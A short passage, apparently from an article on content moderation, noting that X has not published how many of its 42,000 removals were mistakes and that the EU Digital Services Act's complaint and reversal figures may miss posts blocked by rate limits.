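There is even less information about how much useful activity is lost. X does not appear to have published how many of its 42,000 removals were mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many complaints they receive about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. But those figures may miss posts blocked by a rate limit, because the sender may see an error message and give up without complaining.
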